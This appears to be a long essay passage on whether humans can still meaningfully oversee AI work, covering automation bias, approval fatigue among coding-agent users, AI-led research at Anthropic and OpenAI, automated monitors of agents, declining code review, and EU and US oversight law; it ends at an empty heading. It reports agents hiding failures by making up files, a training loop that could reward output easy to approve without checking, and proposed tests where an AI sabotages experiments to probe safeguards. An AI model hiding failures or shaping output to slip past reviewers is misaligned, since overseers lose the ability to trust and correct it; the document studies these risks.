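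Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the doctors had not necessarily lost a skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for the tool to mark something and looked less actively when it was off. In that case the problem was attention, and a few weeks without the tool might have solved it. The study is a good reason to test whether experts get worse after they start using AI, but it leaves some doubt about whether they do and can't show how it would happen.

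### What it means when people approve less

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it acts, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for roughly 750 sessions did it in over 40 percent. The difference could be a result of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests the more of them they see.

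But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic report behind these figures, gives the rate per turn, meaning one user instruction and the work that follows it. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users around 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that people at first approve each step in advance, and later let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

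Either explanation could be true of a particular user. Suppose an agent needs 200 commands to reorganise the test team's logs, and ten of them are mistakes. One engineer reviews each command individually, spends two seconds on each and stops one mistake. A second engineer turns on automatic approval, then spends an hour comparing the new files with the old ones and finds seven mistakes. He is the better supervisor, though he approved no commands himself. But he finds the mistakes only after the agent has made them, which is too late if one command deleted the only copy of a log. A third engineer turns on automatic approval and doesn't check the result, but her approval records look the same as the second engineer's.

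Interruptions can help to distinguish the last two, but a higher rate per turn may mean less than it appears to, because experienced users may have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one instruction typically led to about five actions by the agent if the user was a novice at the task and about 12 if the user was an expert. Experience with Claude Code is not the same as expertise in a task. But if turns lengthened by as much with experience, experienced users would interrupt less often per action than new users, once in about 133 actions compared with once in about 100, even though they interrupted more often per turn.

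The records have other weaknesses. The Greek Courier notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, leaving users who had better reasons to trust it. An interruption may mean only that the user changed her mind.

The larger Anthropic study gives some support to the favourable explanation. Experts gave the agent more to do per instruction, yet their sessions went better. Novices achieved what they wanted, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, experts still met this standard 15 percent of the time, and novices 4 percent. People who know the subject can evidently give an agent a lot of freedom and get good results.

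However, Claude itself rated the users' expertise, partly by whether they corrected it. People who caught its mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts, which makes the experts' success less surprising. A session also counted as a success if the user got what she wanted, so if the leader wanted a shorter test programme and got one, her session would count as a success even if the new programme missed a fault.

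The increase in approvals among code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* is harder to explain as better supervision. Those reviewers were judging finished work and had no obvious later chance to catch mistakes they had let through, so a drop in refusals is more worrying there than at a check made while work is still under way.

### Time for review

An organisation can weaken oversight even if everyone in it stays alert and skilled. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and standard procedures push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. If a reviewer's employer measures how many cases she closes, questioning an AI's output lowers her score, so it becomes reasonable for her to defer. Spatola suggests that people who adapt to such conditions gradually become worse at resisting the system's answer and detecting its errors.

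A company may cut the time for review without deciding that review is unnecessary. Suppose a team receives 20 suggestions a month, 5 percent of them are bad, and its reviewer catches 60 percent of the bad ones. The chance that she catches nothing in a given month is (1 − 0.05 × 0.6)²⁰, or about 54 percent, so management pays for reviews that catch nothing in more than half of all months. If it cuts her hours, nothing bad is likely to happen straight away, and the cut will look like a saving.

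Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described similar pressures. One said she checked less when rushing, even though the quality suffered. Another felt that AI was affecting how much people learned but that those who did not use it would fall behind. The jump in the number of colonoscopies at the Polish centres could have had the same effect on doctors, but the study was not designed to measure it.

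None of these studies tracked how much time organisations allowed for review before and after they introduced AI, and the trial of developers gave everyone the same 35 minutes. The claim that organisations cut the time for review therefore rests mostly on argument.

### People who moved away from the machine

Deference does not always grow with use. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding what should happen to a defendant before trial. The law favoured release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges at first considerably changed how they set bail, although the share of defendants they released rose only a little. Over time, they drifted back towards their old habits.

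This is strong evidence against a general law that people defer more the longer they use a tool, but weaker evidence that they keep their judgement. Judges will override a tool more often if they learn where it goes wrong, but also if they stop looking at it. Stevenson's finding that judges returned to old habits seems to fit better with their having stopped looking.

The direction of the drift may have depended on which choice was more comfortable. The judges moved away from the tool, which often recommended release, and judges risk more criticism for releasing people than for jailing them needlessly. The leader has no such reason to drift away from the agent, because its proposal to drop the file-access test would give her the release date that management wants. The Kentucky result should therefore not reassure her much.

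Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide better evidence that people can recognise a machine's mistakes. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20 that a program calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with the workers' decisions.

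The workers had begun to follow the scores after the program was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. They made these decisions in their ordinary work, with real families, and nobody had warned them which scores were wrong. This is probably the best evidence that a right to refuse can be useful in practice.

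The workers had two advantages that the leader lacks. They spoke to the caller and could look at the records themselves, so they had their own information to compare with the score, while nobody on the test team has read all the logs. They also kept practising the skill they needed, because they had to assess every call whether or not they trusted the program. And a score of 17 comes with no argument, whereas the agent gives the leader a plausible paragraph about redundancy. The study compared right and wrong scores but did not measure whether workers became better or worse at telling them apart over the years.

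### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice from industrial plants to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user takes shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code which passes its tests is correct. She then seldom does the hard thinking that would keep her able to judge the agent, so her next review will be worse.

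The studies support parts of this argument. The silent-defect experiment shows that people can miss faults and remain confident, and Spatola's work suggests that growing reliance makes such lapses more likely. Shen and Tamkin show that people who use AI can fail to learn what they need to know to check its output. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence from brain recordings that people who write essays with AI have weaker connections between brain areas. This tells us little about oversight, because people with weaker connectivity while writing an essay may be just as good at finding errors in one.

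This evidence does not establish that overseeing an agent makes people worse at it. The developers in the trial were learning a new package, and the Polish doctors were still examining the patients themselves. A direct test would assign some experienced engineers to supervise agents for a year and others to do the same work themselves, then compare how many planted faults each group could find without AI. It would also need to measure how much time they had for review, so that faults missed for lack of time are not mistaken for lost skill. The warning is reasonable, but no one has yet tested it this way.

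Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply is fair, but participants in the silent-defect experiment improved after they saw their mistakes, and the child-welfare workers could recognise many wrong scores. Adaptation seems possible if people get feedback or have information of their own. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this, since they think organisations can slow the decline with measures such as breaks and practice without AI.

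They extend the argument to the agents. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and may treat an approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth output. The next version will produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim, and users will scrutinise them even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company rewards approval as a stand-in for properly checked work.

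To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of an agent's plans are bad, and that it can present each plan as a full list of steps or as a short summary. With the full list, reviewers approve 95 percent of the good plans and 40 percent of the bad ones. With the summary, they approve 95 percent of both, because they no longer see what is wrong. Overall, they approve 89.5 percent of plans presented as full lists (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40) and 95 percent of those presented as summaries. Training on approvals would therefore favour the summary, although the plans are no better. The summary would have no advantage if reviewers checked the full steps and caught the same bad plans.

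Some links in this chain are supported by evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and users rated these conversations favourably. They also cite work in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files. But no study here trained a model on tired reviewers' approvals and tested whether its output became easier to approve without careful checking, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

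Developers can also weaken it by rewarding results that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes a hidden test, but many of the questions that research teams ask have no such test. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers are turning to feedback from AI systems, and see this as a further loss of human correction. Such feedback would also reduce the number of approvals from tired people in the training data, though the AI judges may have biases of their own. If the company trains its next agent on the proposals that people accepted, the leader's signature on Friday will count in favour of the paragraph about redundancy, whether or not she had time to check it.

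## Records and testimony from AI laboratories

A tired researcher's approval matters more when the AI system she supervises is helping to build its own successor. AI companies now use their models for this work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research the models do. Almost all of these figures are self-reported, and they mostly cover the amount of work AI does, which is easier to measure than whether anyone could have refused it.

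### What it means for an AI to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and used a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. "Leads" is AL4, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at AL3 or higher, with AL3 meaning the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5.

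As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can meet all the requirements of AL4 without understanding the work. If the leader of the test team approves her agent's shortened programme, the agent has led the task, whether she approves it without checking or first plants faults in a small model and bases her approval on what she finds. Two companies could therefore both report 26 percent even if staff at one check everything and staff at the other check nothing.

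People at Anthropic see only a small part of what the agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. Another system checks completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to people. The monitors look for threats and dangerous patterns of behaviour, so they may well miss an honest mistake, such as dropping a test that the company needs.

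Bodkin and colleagues also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026. He placed Anthropic on the third step, "pushing toward" the fourth. On the third step, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something needs their attention. On the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents. Managing by exception makes omission errors more likely, because people will look only at the problems a system has flagged.

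METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since studied Anthropic, with access to unpublished data and staff between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The reported results also concern the pace of progress, which could double whether or not anyone checks the agents' work properly.

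### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI stressed that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

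That many interventions suggests that OpenAI's researchers were doing more than approving finished work. But Bodkin and colleagues note that the number of interventions does not show whether people understood the code. Reading the code and correcting a faulty assumption counts as one intervention, but so does seeing that the program crashed and telling the agent to try again.

A falling number of interventions is also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over from it steadily less often over a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 40 of 100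 sessions and a researcher notices and corrects 30 of them, leaving 70 sessions without a correction. If she later checks less carefully and notices only ten, 90 sessions will have no correction. Unless the judge finds the mistakes she missed, the measured success rate will rise even though the agent has not improved.

Much of the improvement is probably real, since Claude has also improved on tests that don't depend on anyone's attention. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster and still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

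OpenAI's statement about priorities can be true even if agents make many of the research decisions. A researcher sets a priority when she decides to study why models cheat on tests, but her agent may then choose which tests to examine and what counts as cheating. In the farm trial, the agents influenced the analysts most in choices like these, which came before the final recommendation.

Leaving the choice of what to do next to the agent may often be sensible. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unproductive direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 chose better than the researcher in 51 percent of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent.

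Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Even so, Mythos Preview did not improve on her choice in 36 percent of them. The exercise does not show what the model would have suggested when she was on the right track, and a researcher who always deferred to it would follow those suggestions too.

### Time to read the work

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily better code. But people still have to read the code to review it. An engineer who spent five hours a week reading code in 2024 would need 40 hours to read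 eight times as much at the same speed.

*When AI builds itself* predicted that human review would hold up AI development if people could not review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic. An internal study that Anthropic published in October supports this. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), employees said that checking results and coordinating work had become significant limits. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, though staff may read much less than that.

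Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. Those people may be thinking carefully before they answer, or they may be busy with something else. Either way, the waiting gives a company a reason to want quicker answers. In a ten-hour session, the agent would work for two hours and wait for eight. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session to nine hours, while halving the time people take to answer would shorten it to six. A manager who wants more from the same agents will therefore save much more time by hurrying the people, and the easiest way for them to answer sooner is to check less.

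Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Catching even a third is useful because these bugs had reached users. But the test does not show how many new faults people will miss if they rely on the reviewer and read less themselves.

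The October study also found that the share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 percent in January 2025 to 9 percent in June 2026, which could affect who does the reviewing in future. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and an AI company that hires fewer beginners could end up in the same position. The study can't show that AI caused the change, because Anthropic was also growing quickly and reorganising its departments.

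### What researchers say about their own work

Some AI researchers say they are losing track of what their models produce. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. He said that he barely looks at raw code himself. If he is right, more time for review would not be enough to restore researchers' oversight. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon, who posted that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of Astra, an OpenAI model, to read the output of another. According to roon, people were still reading the code only about one model generation earlier.

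*When AI builds itself* quotes an anonymous Anthropic employee who feels unnecessary on days when everything works. The employee says of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The employee seems to have noticed this only when something went wrong. If so, a long run of good days would not show that the employee understood the work.

Another employee describes asking Claude for help instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Conversations with colleagues can also pass on information that an agent doesn't have. In the invented case, a colleague's remark about an old prototype made the leader doubt whether to drop the file-access test.

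Staff disagree about whether these changes are a loss. In an earlier study of its own workplace, Anthropic found that some engineers feared losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise Claude, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level.

None of these statements shows how common the problem is. Anthropic chose which employees to quote, and Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, so his examples may be the most worrying ones he knew. Long before AI wrote code, researchers also relied on code they had never read. To show that AI has made the problem worse, someone would have to compare how well researchers understand their projects now with how well they understood them before AI.

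The statements also don't show that anyone approved a bad suggestion, since a researcher who feels lost may compensate by testing everything twice. Researchers' claims that they are in control aren't reassuring either, because the analysts in the farm trial were poor judges of their agent's influence.

Surveys reach more people but have some of the same weaknesses. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Diario Popular reports that in October some employees said in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall level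 of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Researchers who misjudge how much AI speeds up their work may also misjudge how closely they check its suggestions.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

Code reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI are closed to outsiders, but those in open-source projects are public. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, when their methods detected no use of AI agents, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of the later period, at least 17 percent of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183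 percent more code per quarter than in early 2024.

In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on changes with some sign of it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention. The drop was similar in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects with looser review don't fully explain it.

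Most of the drop comes from longer changes. The monthly data imply that the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. A reviewer who leaves one comment may have read all 600 lines or only the first hundred. Some of the added lines may need little reading, since the count includes files generated by a program.

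The fall in comments may have other innocent explanations. The code may have improved, or an AI reviewer may have caught the obvious faults first, leaving people less to say. Bodkin and colleagues counted only people's comments on particular lines, so a reviewer who put all her objections in a summary would be counted as having made none. Comments also fell sharply on changes with no trace of AI, which could mean that much of this code came from AI after all or that reviewing habits changed for other reasons.

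The share of changes that got any human review fell much less. For changes without traces of AI, it was close to 80 percent in both periods. For changes with traces of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their volume of changes. Reviewers therefore still approve most changes, but it is unclear how closely they read them.

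The decline was clearest among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, apparently with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5 to 15 percent. In the repositories that were active throughout, the decline was smaller, to a median of about 40 percent. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. Some may make thousands of trivial updates that nobody needs to read.

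### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

To find out whether fewer comments do harm, researchers would need to know how many faults get through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automated AI research, several of which concern oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. By the paper's definition, a person has oversight to the extent that she understands the research process and exercises informed control over it. Approval from someone who does not understand the work therefore does little to close the gap.

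Suppose a laboratory's work needs 100 hours of careful review a week but gets only 80, a gap of 20. AI agents then double the amount of work, and staff increase their review time to 120 hours. If the work is as error-prone as before, it needs 200 hours of review and the gap grows to 80. If the agents make so few mistakes that each piece of work needs only half as much review, 100 hours are enough and the gap closes. Chan and colleagues think automation could either widen or close the gap, because agents produce more work to check but also leave detailed logs and can free researchers to spend more time checking.

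One proposed measure is a survey after each high-stakes decision, such as whether to launch a training run. Respondents would report whether an AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into the sign-off process, but warn that researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. Some may also leave it out unintentionally, as the analysts in the farm trial may have done.

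A company could also use software to record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output, then compare this with the amount of output to see whether review time per change is falling. The software would not show how hard anyone was thinking, and employees might reasonably object to having their screens monitored.

The most informative measure is probably what Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and records who reviewed it, how they reviewed it, what faults it contained and when someone found them. Suppose the company finds faults in 60 of 1,000 changes that nobody reviewed, 58 of 1,000 that someone approved within a minute, and 20 of 1,000 that someone read for half an hour. It would then have good reason to think that quick approvals achieve almost nothing. However, staff may save their longest reviews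 for the riskiest changes, which would make long reviews look less effective than they are. The counts also omit faults that nobody has found yet, which may include the worst ones.

Chan and colleagues also propose instructing an AI to sabotage experiments in a safe copy of the company's systems, to see how often the safeguards catch it. This shows how the safeguards perform in a test, but people may be less alert on an ordinary day. A simpler step is to list which actions AI systems may take without approval. In the invented company, the list would show whether the agent could remove a test from the programme without asking the leader.

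Chan and colleagues consider the survey, the time records and the permission lists the most feasible places for companies to start tracking oversight, and the retrospectives the most laborious. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some related figures, such as the interventions in OpenAI's agent tasks. But Bodkin and colleagues, who propose comprehension audits, point out that none of the published figures measures whether staff understand the work. Neither company has said what value of any figure would make it slow down. Outsiders may soon be able to collect better data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access to its internal systems as its own employees have.

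### Two tests of AI-led research

A faulty program often fails eventually, but scientists may disagree for years about whether a research finding is wrong. The results of AI-led research so far seem to depend on whether someone can score the answer.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents powered by Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent.

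The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents also had much more time, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, a team that refused to try the agents' methods would have missed a large, measurable improvement. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers later produced a similar result, when their best methods beat human ideas on the failures that both covered.

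In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary research by giving agents unpublished research questions that human authors had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two cases are too few to show how often AI-led research fails, and authors may be harsh on anyone who answers their question differently. But the study suggests that an agent can do all the technical work and still produce research that experts on the subject won't accept. Anthropic's agents could measure their progress by a score, but an open-ended question has none, so someone has to judge whether the agent answered it well.

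The original authors were well placed to do this because they had worked on the questions themselves. They had practical discretion, whereas a researcher who had only read the agents' papers might have found nothing wrong with them. A laboratory that gives agents a question no person has worked on will have nobody like these authors to ask. The engineer who designed the file-access test still works at the company, so the leader of the test team can ask about it before Friday, and she might learn something that the release logs don't show.

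## What the law requires of the person who can say no

The figures that AI companies publish do not show whether the people who approve an AI's work could have refused it. Judges and regulators face the same problem when a bank, hospital or police force says that a person made the final decision. They mostly deal with loans, medical treatment and arrests, and few of their rules apply directly to a research team. But they have had to work out how to tell whether someone who could refuse on paper could also refuse in practice, and who should be held responsible for the result when that person could not.

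### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

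Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the score was only advice to the lender, SCHUFA had not made such a decision.

The CJEU held that the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low, and the CJEU relied on this finding to conclude that the score affected OQ significantly. A company that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

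Otherwise, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. After the judgment, such scoring is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person being scored explicitly consents. In any of these cases, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

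The lender was formally free to approve OQ's loan, but the Court looked instead at what lenders do when a score is low. That is a sensible test, but a lender whose decisions usually match the scores may not be relying on them. A bank that read every application might have refused the same people without a score.

The CJEU did not set a percentage or say how a court should measure reliance. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, so a score that lenders relied on less might not count as a decision. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows the scoring, according to Michalsons.

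Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it does not apply to an agent's proposal to drop a software test. It could apply if the test team's leader asked the agent to rank job applicants and interviewed the top five without looking at the rest. The other applicants might then argue that the agent had rejected them, even though she was free to interview anyone.

### What an overseer must be able to do

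The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

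- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The power to disregard the output is formal discretion. The duties about understanding and interpretation contribute to practical discretion, but Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer should have or require that she have information the system lacked. The leader would already meet the requirement about automation bias because she knows she is likely to follow the agent, but that awareness would not give her three days to plant faults in a small model.

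*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. A provider can warn about overreliance in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases the overseer must review each day.

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. It forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This protects people less if both reviewers look at the same two photographs and know what the system concluded. Lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

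American regulators have tried setting conditions on the advice. Congress exempted software from medical device regulation if it merely informs doctors and lets them evaluate its recommendations. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes how the Food and Drug Administration interpreted this exemption in 2022. To qualify, software could not be for urgent decisions, because people tend to rely on it when time is short. It could not offer only one recommendation, because people would tend to defer to it. It also had to give the doctor enough information to evaluate its recommendations.

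The leader's agent would fail these standards. It makes one proposal, she has to decide by Friday, and its paragraph on redundancy does not let her check whether the two tests measure the same fault. But Price doubts that even software that passes would get a proper review. The approach assumes a professional with the time, training and inclination to evaluate recommendations, and busy doctors may pick the first one on the list.

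### How far the AI Act reaches researchers

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a package of amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

Even then, these duties will not apply to many researchers. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

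Neither exclusion covers everything a researcher does. A coding agent that a company sells to banks and shops as well as laboratories was not developed solely for research. A professor who uses a commercial hiring tool to choose between applicants for a laboratory job is recruiting staff, so she can't rely on the exclusion just because the job is in research.

The exclusions hardly matter for the test team, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and the Act does not list choosing safety tests for a language model as a high-risk use. An employer that rejects a job applicant on an AI's advice will therefore have stricter oversight duties than a team that drops a safety test on an AI's advice, even if wrongly dropping the test could affect far more people.

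### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Laws like these may do harm if the overseer cannot do what they require. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. For example, London police officers checking matches from a facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they were.

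Green concludes that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. An agency that would not dare let a faulty program decide alone can adopt it once a person is in charge, although that person may catch few of its mistakes. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of a program that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public raised concerns, the service called the program only a "second opinion".

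Some regulators warn that a program's decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with it too often. Green objects that people tend to override programs in the wrong cases. If a program is right in 95 of 100 cases and an official overrides it in 20 to show that she is independent, at least 15 of her overrides are mistakes. If a program needs frequent correction, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

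Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but it upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green argues that a program can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so one that cannot change any is useless.

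A judge could escape this dilemma by treating the score as a reason to investigate. Suppose a high score prompts her to order a psychiatric report, and the report persuades her to change the sentence. The program has affected the outcome, but she has her own reason for the change, which would be sufficient without the score. Researchers who refrain from acting on an AI's suggestions use them in the same way. But a judge may sincerely and wrongly believe that the score made no difference to her.

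Green would keep people overseeing algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it and decide better with its help. The public or an elected body would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without the reviewers' approval. A company that followed the first part of this proposal could not count the leader's right to refuse as a safeguard until it had evidence that people in her position refuse bad proposals.

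Collecting such evidence takes time, and people may make worse decisions while they wait for a useful tool. A reviewer who catches few mistakes may also be better than none. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, which answers part of this objection. In those uses, the harm from waiting has to be weighed against the harm an untested arrangement could do.

Another reply is that a reviewer does more than catch mistakes. Price notes that patients may want a doctor involved because they think a decision by machine harms their dignity, regardless of its accuracy. A person can also listen to an objection and answer for the outcome. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

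This supports the right to contest a decision more than it supports having a reviewer. An official who reopens a case and hears new evidence offers people more than one who only signs the first decision. But even a good appeal procedure helps only those who know there is something to appeal. If the test team drops the file-access test and the released model later deletes a customer's files, the customer is unlikely to learn that the test ever existed.

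### Who takes the blame

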